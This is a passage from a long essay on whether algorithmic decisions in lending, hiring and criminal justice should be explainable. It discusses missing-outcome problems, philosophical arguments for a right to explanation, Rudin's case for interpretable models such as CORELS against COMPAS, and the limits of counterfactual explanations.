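Krishnan's answer on discrimination has the same problem. A lender can compare the approval rates of two groups without knowing any outcomes, but to compare how often it refuses creditworthy people in each group, it has to know which refused applicants were creditworthy.

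### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400, and 10 of them repay. This suggests that about 100 of the 400 would have repaid. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 160. The share of right decisions would then be between 81 and 91 percent, which makes 67 percent very unlikely. But the other 30 default, so the experiment doubles the lender's defaults and leaves 30 people with debts they couldn't repay. The lender could reduce the damage by choosing only applicants just below the threshold, but it would then learn little about the rest.

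An outcome audit, which compares predicted defaults with actual ones, puts no extra borrowers at risk. But it covers only the applicants the lender accepted, and the results for a five-year loan may arrive after the economy has changed. For refused applicants, auditors can check the files for mistakes. They could have caught the mistake about Ruth's repaid debt without knowing whether she would have repaid the new loan.

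Comparing decision-makers can reveal more about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants either to the system above or to a more lenient loan officer. Out of 1,000 applicants, she approves 800, and 100 of them default. If she approves everyone the system would have approved, her 200 additional borrowers account for 70 of the defaults, and the other 130 repaid. At least 130 of the system's 400 refusals were therefore probably wrong, and its share of right decisions is at most about 84 percent. The share could still be as low as 64 percent, because both would refuse the remaining 200 applicants and the bank can't observe whether they would have repaid. The calculation fails if the officer refuses some people the system would approve.

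Other lenders' records allow a similar check, since some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere. But these applicants may have been better risks than those every lender refused, and a higher interest rate may have caused some of their defaults.

### When people dispute the measure

Testing works best where the right answer soon becomes clear and people agree on what it is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have tested them thoroughly in real use. They think the need for explanation arises when nobody can fully specify what a system should achieve. For example, a lender may want its decisions to be fair but be unable to express everything it means by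 fairness in code. More data can reduce uncertainty about who will repay, but it can't complete the definition of fairness.

The accuracy of a hiring model is hard to judge because the employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and it has no measure of performance as clear or as widely accepted as loan repayment. A model might accurately predict who will stay for two years, but some people stay because they are good at the job and others because they can't find a better one. If the employer uses managers' ratings instead, the model's predictions may reflect the managers' prejudices as well as the employees' abilities. Two models could each be 90 percent accurate on their own measure and recommend different people.

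An employer who dismisses someone never sees what that person would have done next. A random trial would mean keeping some of the people the system selected for dismissal. An employer might accept that when the reason was weak sales, but would be unlikely to when it was suspected theft. Even then, the trial would not settle whether sales were a fair measure of the employee's work. Wu and Zhang's face classifier is an extreme case of this problem, because it reproduced its labels very well and critics objected to the labels themselves.

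People who put accuracy first can fairly reply that explanations don't supply the missing outcomes either. The table for the 1,000 applicants would be the same if the lender had used a scorecard. Ruth can learn from a letter that the debt counted against her, but not whether she would have repaid the loan. Similarly, if an applicant objects that a model marked her down for changing jobs, we would need repayment records to judge her objection. Reasons may even discourage people from looking for those records by making an untested policy sound sensible, as the theory behind radical mastectomy did.

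But some mistakes don't depend on the missing outcomes. The debt on Ruth's file was false whether or not she would have repaid the loan, and an employee can't object that sales were the wrong measure unless he knows his employer used them. Explanations can also speed up testing. If a lender knows that its model marks down people who change jobs, it can offer its 40 trial loans to applicants refused only because of this, instead of choosing from all 400 refused applicants. It can then find out sooner whether the model is wrong about them.

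## The case that people are owed reasons

The arguments so far depend on whether explanations lead to more correct decisions. Several philosophers think that organisations owe people reasons for important decisions even when doing so would not change any decision. On this view, a lender that rightly refuses an applicant but won't say why has still done something wrong. They disagree about what the wrong is, and so about which organisations owe reasons, to whom, and in how much detail.

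### Planning under rules and challenging decisions

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in their position have a right to an explanation. She thinks a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument has six steps:

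1. People need to be able to influence the rules that apply to them, plan their lives under those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
2. The need is especially weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid, because a few people there can damage others' prospects by mistake or for bad reasons.
3. Complicated rules and opaque models make informed self-advocacy difficult.
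4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Organisations can give suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to those explanations.

Planning and accountability depend on each other. Spending years qualifying for a profession makes sense only if you can expect someone to correct a mistake about your qualifications. But planning and accountability require different information, as recourse and contesting do. To plan, an applicant needs to know the rules and what generally causes the results they reward, such as what helps people repay loans. To challenge a decision, she needs to know the rule and the organisation's reasons for it.

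One objection to the fourth step is that evidence of unfairness might be enough without reasons. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the score. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. Applicants therefore often need reasons to make use of evidence, but a public auditor might not, and an auditor could investigate without waiting for a complaint.

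The fifth step raises a dilemma about cost. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, a detailed one may be too hard to use, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and that people get free expert help. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could ring a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing.

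Under this proposal, an organisation could still use a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that roughly match its behaviour. Such rules may be wrong about a particular case, so Vredenburgh makes the requirement depend on what is at stake. If a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. She would accept more abstract explanations for systems that distribute other benefits.

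### An accurate system that hides its criteria

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines GOV-1, a system that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. It chooses at least as well as any group of people or other software. It is fair, rejected applicants can have another system reconsider their case, and the government answers for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to study abroad, work for higher grades or keep her role in the students' union. Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

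We can also use this argument to judge how much explanation is enough. The student needs to know about patterns that hold for most people, such as a degree being almost essential, but not about the model's internal calculations or a quirk that raises the chances of a few unusual applicants by 0.02 percent. Investigators could look for such patterns by comparing many questionnaires with the results, without examining the model's internal workings. She would also need to know more than one way to get the job, because the change that a program counts as smallest may be very hard for her to make.

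GOV-1 doesn't quite show that reasons matter when they change no outcome. If the student knew the criteria, she might prepare differently and get the job. The quality of the selection would stay the same, and the case for putting accuracy first rests only on that quality. GOV-1 is therefore a good objection to that case, but the interest it protects is partly an interest in results.

### Legitimate power

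Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates reasons from outcomes more completely. He thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Good decisions show only that someone is using power for the right ends. It also matters whether that person has the right to decide and follows proper procedures, which include publicly known rules, consistent treatment and a chance to see the evidence and respond. In his view, the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

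Lazar argues that power exercised in secret can't meet these standards. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picked, and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove their authority, and he thinks the town has failed to give them any. If he is right, explanations are part of what makes power legitimate, as well as a way of checking it.

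Lazar thinks that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, because the public is entitled to settle who exercises power and how. If a decision was right on its merits, the person it concerned may have no complaint, but the public still does. Organisations need not explain every decision, but they must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules and data a system used, who was responsible for it, and whether an equally good model would have decided differently.

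Lazar also compares a society that relies on opaque models to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is less convincing for a well-tested model, because a society that adopts one has a reason to rely on it, while the believer in horoscopes was just lucky. But Lazar claims only that relying on opaque processes makes a society less self-governing, which could be true even if the reliance were sensible.

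### Giving someone due consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which govern how they treat a person's case, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence, including evidence that a decision-maker ignores and evidence that it is morally wrong to use. Others concern how the decision-maker acts on the evidence.

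Suppose Ruth had sent her lender proof that she had repaid the debt, and the lender's software had no way to use it. On this account, the lender might have wronged her even if it would have refused her anyway for another reason. A truthful letter afterwards would tell her about the wrong but not undo it. Opacity matters because a lender that can't tell what its model did with her file can't easily know whether it gave her case proper consideration. Grant and colleagues treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems, though other reasons could outweigh it.

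### Private firms

Ruth's lender is a private company, and these accounts differ most over what such companies owe. Vredenburgh thinks private institutions owe people reasons when people can't reasonably avoid them, though she doesn't think applicants are owed an equal say in a firm's rules. She treats credit as an entitlement and considers one refusal of credit more serious than one rejected job application. She therefore thinks lenders should explain every refusal, whereas employers may have to explain their hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination. She leaves open how many other decisions in the labour market require reasons.

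Lazar's most demanding standards apply to organisations that govern, which means setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. He thinks large online platforms do this when they police speech or copyright, often removing more than the law requires. A bank has power over Ruth, but it may not govern her. Vaassen's argument depends on how much a decision affects someone's life, so it applies to banks and insurers as much as to governments. It is weaker for one employer among many, because an applicant's plans seldom depend on a single firm's criteria.

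*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that people can't give informed consent to a system they know little about, and that their consent isn't voluntary if the only provider of something they need uses that system. On this view, a firm can't defend such a system by saying that its customers agreed to it. Lazar likewise thinks consent counts only when there is a reasonable alternative. A borrower with ten lenders to choose from seems to have one, unless all ten rely on the same credit score. Vredenburgh says that detailed personal explanations matter less in a society where banks have to use several scoring models.

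### Objections to a right to explanation

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to explanation or want to limit it. In Huang and Grote's summary, critics object that the right demands far more openness than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice have provided. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

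Vredenburgh can point to institutions that already give reasons. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, employers should have clear rules and record why they acted, and American agencies must explain a proposed rule when they ask for public comments. She also applies the right to explanation to human bureaucracies, so she doesn't hold machines to a higher standard. *Explanation and Agency* (Jongepier and Keymolen 2022) similarly defends a general right to explanation when people or machines make choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand. Lazar adds that an institution can state its procedure, evidence and rationale without investigating anyone's private motives. These replies are strong for dismissals and official decisions but weaker for hiring, where employers often reject people without comment and Vredenburgh herself asks for much less.

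Huang and Grote report that Taylor also doubts whether explanations of a model always capture what made the difference to its decision. Someone who shares that doubt might judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. Lazar thinks this works in medicine because researchers can run trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get well. But Ruth's lender can't find out whether she would have repaid, and its interests differ from hers.

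Grote and Paulo objected in 2025 that laypeople can't use explanations of models, because interpreting them correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field. Vredenburgh's free experts are one answer, although someone has to pay for them. Counterfactual explanations are another, and Huang and Grote note that children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently sometime between the ages of five and twelve. But even an explanation that an applicant fully understands may not concern the figure that is wrong.

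Another proposal is to publish information about the whole system. Buijsman describes a version in which an organisation discloses the system's goals, how developers turned them into technical targets, its error rates and biases, and how well human oversight and appeals work. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions also gives organisations an incentive to understand and validate their own systems. Buijsman replies that people could use this information to object to the whole system, but would still struggle to challenge individual decisions. Even if every figure the lender published were accurate, Ruth would still not know about the debt on her file. Publication would do much more to satisfy Lazar, who mainly wants explanations of systems.

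Some systems also stop working well if people know enough to game them. In such cases Lazar would give explanations to the public's representatives, in confidence if necessary. That could fulfil a duty to the public, but it would not help Vaassen's student decide what to study. Vredenburgh would instead tell people what causes good results, so that those who act on the information become more likely to repay a loan or do a job well.

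### Justifications under the rules

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) thinks refused borrowers need a justification under the rules that apply to them rather than a technical account of the model. In his credit example, one method attributes 40 percent of a refusal to the applicant's age of 55. Another shows that the bank would have approved him at 50 or younger. The applicant might use this to complain of discrimination, but neither result gives the bank's grounds for refusing him. General weights can also mislead, since income might account for half the weight across all applicants even when credit history decided a particular refusal.

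Górski compares the bank to a court that consults an expert. A Polish judge may rely on the expert's opinion but can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided. A bank that buys a credit score should likewise set out the facts and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and explain how they justify the refusal. It should also say what kinds of data it used and why they were relevant. The bank might tell Ruth in its letter that it refuses applicants with unpaid debts above a certain amount and that her file lists such a debt. She could then dispute the debt or the policy.

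A justification can mislead the applicant because it need not describe how the bank reached its decision. Suppose the model lowered Ruth's score mainly because she had changed jobs, and an employee later noticed the debt and cited it in the letter. Ruth could have the debt removed and still be rejected when she applied again. Lazar argues that justification alone is not enough for a similar reason. It can show that a decision was permissible without showing how the organisation reached it or who had the authority to make it. He adds that we may need explanations most when a decision was not justified.

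Górski's standard is nevertheless stricter than it first appears. A bank that wrote only that Ruth scored 0.78 and needed 0.80 would be doing what the judge may not do. It would have to find grounds for the refusal in its own rules, and if it found none, it could not use the score instead. He suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the applicant's file and the output of technical methods, supported by a set of logical rules because language models sometimes state falsehoods.

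### What people's preferences can show

Research that Vaassen cites found that people trust decisions more when they come with a plausible explanation, though they may still care more about accuracy in some settings. Lazar answers an objection about medicine, in which a patient prefers a treatment that is proven to work better over one that doctors can explain. If a survey found that most people agreed with this patient but wanted reasons when an employer rejected them, those preferences would fit Lazar's view that medicine is a special case and Vaassen's concern about whether people can plan their careers.

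Such a survey would not settle whether anyone has a duty to give reasons. Even if most people preferred a court that convicted more accurately without giving reasons, a defendant could still be entitled to hear the case against him. Wanting an explanation does not create a right to one either, since people want many things that nobody owes them. Preferences matter more on some accounts than on others. If a right must impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject, as Vredenburgh holds, it would be relevant if many people were willing to give up explanations for better medical results. On Lazar's account, the public could authorise an opaque diagnostic system through a democratic process, but a survey is not one. A patient who agrees to an opaque diagnosis gives up only her own explanation, whereas a majority that prefers accurate hiring software would be giving up other people's.

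## The case that interpretable models can be as accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A clinic would have to give up one or the other if an opaque model found 950 of 1,000 sick patients and a simpler one found 900, but Rudin argues that such choices are much rarer than people think.

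Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income, age and missed payments. She reports that complex models often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided analysts have prepared the data well. She accepts that some high-stakes decision might require an opaque model, but says she had never encountered such a decision in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit.

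Rudin also thinks a readable model can end up more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with it. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, and the most accurate models they found were simple. This is one project described by a participant, and she doesn't say how much accuracy improved, but it supports Buijsman's tentative claim that explanations help developers repair errors.

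Rudin's example from lending is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

### Three rules against 130 factors

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

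- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

| | CORELS rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex and prior offences | More than 130 factors |
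| Formula | Public | Secret |
| Price | Free | Licence fee |
| Accuracy in Broward County, according to Rudin | Equal to COMPAS | Equal to the rule list |

Rudin says the two also have similar rates of false positives and false negatives, but she gives no percentages. They could be equally accurate and still both be wrong often.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

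If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting set of rules is short enough for a defendant to check and dispute. He might object, for example, that the first rule treats young men differently from young women.

Models that use fewer factors also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors with a 1 percent chance of error, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of files will contain at least one. With three factors, about 3 percent of files will.

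The rule list performed as well as COMPAS, which shows that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret formula. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, so the result doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. For that claim, she relies on other studies, which found standard and interpretable methods about equally good at predicting reoffending.

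### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin uses the effect to explain why accurate models can be simple. It also produces predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. This might give Ruth a ground for appeal if an equally accurate model would have approved her.

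Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

*R*(θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + θ }.

Here *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is a model's error on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error allowed. If the best model misjudges 20 percent of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges at most 21 percent.

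The set tends to be large when chance strongly affects outcomes. Nothing in Paul's file suggested that he would lose his job, so no model could have used it to predict his default. A complex model can fit many small irregularities in past loans, but if most of them are due to chance, models that ignore them will do about as well on new applicants.

A large set of accurate models probably includes groups of similar models, and some of those models are likely to be simple. Suppose one accurate model predicts default from debt using a jagged curve. A smooth curve through the middle of it gives almost the same predictions, so if the set extends far enough around the jagged curve, it includes the smooth one too.

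This last step requires simple models to approximate complex ones, and it can fail if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. "Simple" here can also mean only a smoother mathematical function, which a loan officer may still be unable to follow. The set also grows with θ, the amount of accuracy a lender is willing to give up, so a larger θ makes it easier to find a simple model that counts as equally good.

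Semenova and her co-authors suggest a quick test. An analyst runs several standard methods on the data, and if they all perform about equally well, the set of accurate models is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple one. They also studied 52 datasets, making decision trees deeper or polynomials more complicated one step at a time. In every dataset, the error fell at first and then levelled off.

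None of this guarantees an accurate interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and interpretability conflict when none of the accurate models is interpretable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows that every possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so each case needs to be tested.

### Tests before 2025

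Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues compared simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a simple model was as accurate as a complex one on almost 70 percent of them. This supports Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability often do not conflict, but the simple models were less accurate on roughly three datasets in ten.

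*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an older comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which the best opaque method was on average less than 5 percent more accurate than the best interpretable one. The review calls this difference modest, but a gap of about that size causes the imaginary clinic to miss 50 patients.

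In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested three opaque and four interpretable methods on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors. The schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and his colleagues also measured how many of the students ranked in the top quarter failed, and how many of the houses ranked in the top quarter sold for at least $645,000.

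| Problem and measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students, top quarter correct | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, top quarter correct | 85% | 78% |

One percentage point is only about ten students, which could easily be chance. The difference in the last row is more serious, and overall accuracy does not show it. If assessors inspected 5,400 houses, the opaque model would send them to about 380 more houses above the price limit.

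Bell and his colleagues also questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, asking them to predict a model's output and to name its most important feature. On average, people did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree simply chose the feature at the top as the most important.

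These results are a good reason not to assume that staff understand a model just because it is a tree. But Ruth's task is rather different from the ones tested. She only needs to read the points for her own debt off a scorecard, not guess what the model will do with a stranger's file. Bell and his colleagues also concede that their question about the most important feature was confusing, because they showed people one case but asked about the whole model.

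### Credit data and pretrained models

The newest opaque competitors are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial data tables. A lender gives such a model its past loans and the new applications, and without further training the model predicts which applicants will default.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. It measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; guessing would score 50 percent. The best pretrained model, TabPFN-3, averaged 76.4 percent. The best conventional method, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, averaged 75.0 percent, and logistic regression averaged 71.5 percent.

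A gap of five points between the best model and logistic regression is hard to square with Rudin's 2018 statement that such simple methods often do as well as complex ones. However, the benchmark did not include the kinds of interpretable model she now recommends. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, calls purely linear models too simple for many problems, since they require risk to rise or fall steadily with age, for instance. She prefers optimised decision trees and additive models, which have the form

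*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …

Each term in an additive model can be a curve that a person can plot and read, and a few terms can combine two inputs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, as competitive on tabular data. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on many inputs acting together. We don't know how much of the five-point gap a good additive model would close.

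In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but only with one another. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. A lender that tries one interpretable method and finds it inaccurate has therefore learned little about how accurate the others would be.

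Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately than TabPFN-3. Its average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the real rate, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. Ruth's lender, which approves anyone above 0.80, would accept riskier borrowers than it intended if it used TabPFN-3's estimates directly. Lenders can correct the estimates in a separate step, as Baesens and his colleagues point out, and the error has little effect if they only rank applicants.

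Some developers are trying to make pretrained models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses the same kind of pretraining to produce the curves of an additive model. If such models came close to TabPFN-3's accuracy on loan data, they would considerably strengthen Rudin's case.

### Text, video and whole applications

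Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate at processing images and language. She explains this with the same theory. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance plays little part and the fine detail that a complex model learns is useful. Baesens and his colleagues also report excellent results for neural networks in credit when the data include text or connections between borrowers.

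The claim that simple models are enough is therefore weakest when an organisation uses free text or video interviews, or has a language model read the whole application. Text and video don't come as a table of meaningful features, and a rule about one word or one pixel would make little sense. When a language model turns a ten-page application into a single score, there is no short list of inputs that someone could assign points to.

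One response is to build networks whose reasoning people can follow. Rudin describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training pictures. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. The approach suits birds because experts agree that the shape of a head is evidence of the species. It would be harder to defend for assessing job interviews, because a candidate's smile may resemble a successful employee's without being a reason to hire her.

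An organisation could also use a language model only to extract facts from an applicant's letter, such as her years of experience and reasons for leaving past jobs, and then use a scorecard to make the decision from those facts. The applicant could check them against what she wrote. But the scorecard would leave out anything nobody had thought to extract, which might include the most useful parts of the letter.

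Still, the success of neural networks at recognising speech doesn't by itself justify an opaque hiring model. Working out what a candidate said is a different task from predicting how well she will do the job. Luck, managers and colleagues affect job performance, so Rudin's argument about noise may well apply to predicting it, even if it doesn't apply to transcribing speech.

### How a small gap adds up

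Suppose lenders make 10 million decisions a year. An opaque model gets 11 percent wrong and an interpretable one gets 12 percent wrong, a gap similar to the overall one in Bell's tests. The interpretable model then makes 1.2 million mistakes, 100,000 more than the opaque one.

Explanations could make up the difference in accuracy if they helped lenders correct enough of the interpretable model's errors. Lenders would have to correct one in twelve of those errors if they corrected none of the opaque model's, and a larger share if they corrected some.

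Banks search huge numbers of transfers for criminal money, and nobody appeals when a bank misses some. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that even a small improvement in detection could bring enormous social benefits, so a rule that kept banks from using the best model could prevent those benefits. Babic and Cohen similarly accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and think it is better to face this openly than to rely on post-hoc explanations.

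### Rudin's two rules

Rudin proposes two rules that a government could adopt:

- **A ban where there is an equal alternative:** organisations may not use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one "with the same level of performance" exists.
- **A duty to report:** organisations that introduce black box models must "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

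She considers the duty to report weaker than the ban, but thinks it might have a similar effect. It would force organisations to try interpretable methods and let the public judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of clarity.

The ban depends on what "the same level of performance" means. In Bell's housing data, the two kinds of model were nearly equal in overall accuracy but seven points apart on the houses that assessors would visit. A regulator would have to choose the measure and decide how large a gap to ignore. For loans, it would also have to accept that lenders know outcomes only for the applicants they approved.

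It is also hard to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use an opaque one, but a company that sells opaque scores has little reason to search hard for a free replacement. It could meet the duty to report by publishing the results of a badly built scorecard. Rudin describes the same problem in research, where researchers tend to put less effort into tuning the methods they want to beat. She expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need access to the data. Outsiders could test COMPAS because the Broward County records are public, but banks keep their customers' records confidential. Baesens and his colleagues suggest secure facilities where researchers could test pretrained models on confidential data. A regulator could use similar facilities to compare opaque models with interpretable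 ones.

Finding the best short list of rules or the best scorecard is a hard computational problem, but it has become faster. CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute, and Rudin wrote in 2025 that computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Billa and colleagues still found that methods designed to produce very simple models took significantly longer to train. A bigger expense is probably the analysts who choose meaningful features and check the results with people who know the field. Many organisations don't have such analysts, and are more tempted to do without them when a pretrained model works without tuning. Pretrained models have their own drawbacks, including licence fees and dependence on the supplier.

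To fund this work, Rudin proposes paying a lump sum to whoever develops an interpretable model, which would then become public. She expects academics and charities to take an interest in problems whose solutions serve the public good. This could work well for predicting reoffending, where many courts need much the same tool and currently pay for licences. It is less suited to lending, because each bank has different customers and would not want to give its model to competitors. A bank would probably have to pay for its own search for an interpretable model, and part of the benefit would go to applicants like Ruth, whom it has already turned away.

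## Whether explanations let people overturn wrong decisions

A bank that keeps an opaque model can still give refused applicants a post-hoc explanation. The argument for preferring explained errors assumes that such explanations help applicants find mistakes and get decisions reversed. In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described how that might work. An applicant compares the explanation with her own sense of what should matter, and if she learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she has reason to suspect the model. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that she has found a fault in the model, but prove that her refusal may still be right.

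### Errors near the applicant

They found a case like this in a set of 1,000 German loan records. They trained a decision tree on most of the records and let it grow without limit. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, but it would have approved the same person for 1,382. Applications this similar should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions must be wrong.

The applicant can't tell which decision is wrong. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.80 and the applicant's real chance of repaying is 0.77 for either amount, but the model estimates 0.77 for the smaller loan and 0.81 for the larger one. The refusal is then correct, and the error that the counterfactual explanation exposes is the approval the applicant would have got by asking for 38 marks more. If the real chance were 0.81 for both amounts, the refusal would be the mistake, but the explanation would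 be the same.

A LIME attribution proves even less. For the same applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive slope, although larger loans are usually harder to repay. Even if that intuition is right and LIME's linear formula fits the model closely, this shows only that some of the model's probabilities near the applicant are inaccurate. The model might estimate a repayment probability of 0.60 for this loan and 0.62 for a slightly larger one when the true probabilities are 0.61 and 0.59. All four are far below 0.80, so the bank would be right to refuse both loans.

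Anchors, a method from the developers of LIME, looks for a short rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. In a smaller tree trained on the German records, one such rule combined a certain type of current account with a loan of more than 31 months. The tree refused all 83 past applicants who met it. Someone might reasonably believe that people with enough savings should get such loans, and ten of the 83 had enough. If that belief is correct, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten, but it may have been right to refuse an applicant with no savings. An applicant with enough savings has a much stronger case because her refusal contradicts a correct rule, but she could show that without the Anchors explanation.

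All three results assume that the applicant's intuition is sound, which it may not be. People expect similar applicants to get the same decision, but a bank can lend to an 18-year-old and not to a 17-year-old. They expect a higher income to help, but very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment.

How much this matters depends on what the applicant wants. Huang and Grote consider evidence good enough to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. A strange counterfactual might meet that standard, but it would be weak evidence, since most models make some errors. The tree that refused the 1,344-mark loan was particularly inaccurate. It judged 68 percent of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70 percent.

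The theorems also concern methods that probe a model from outside. But a scorecard can show how a faulty rule affected an applicant's result. Suppose she missed the threshold by 0.12 in log-odds and lost 0.20 for changing jobs. If the bank accepts that the penalty is unjustified and the rest of the scorecard is sound, she should have passed. A bank with an opaque model could accept the same objection and still not know what her score should have been. Buijsman's claim that people need explanations to challenge faulty reasoning is therefore most convincing when the model is interpretable.

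### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, overlooked facts, and disagreement among equally good models. Each can justify a reversal based on the bank's own aim of lending to people who are likely enough to repay.

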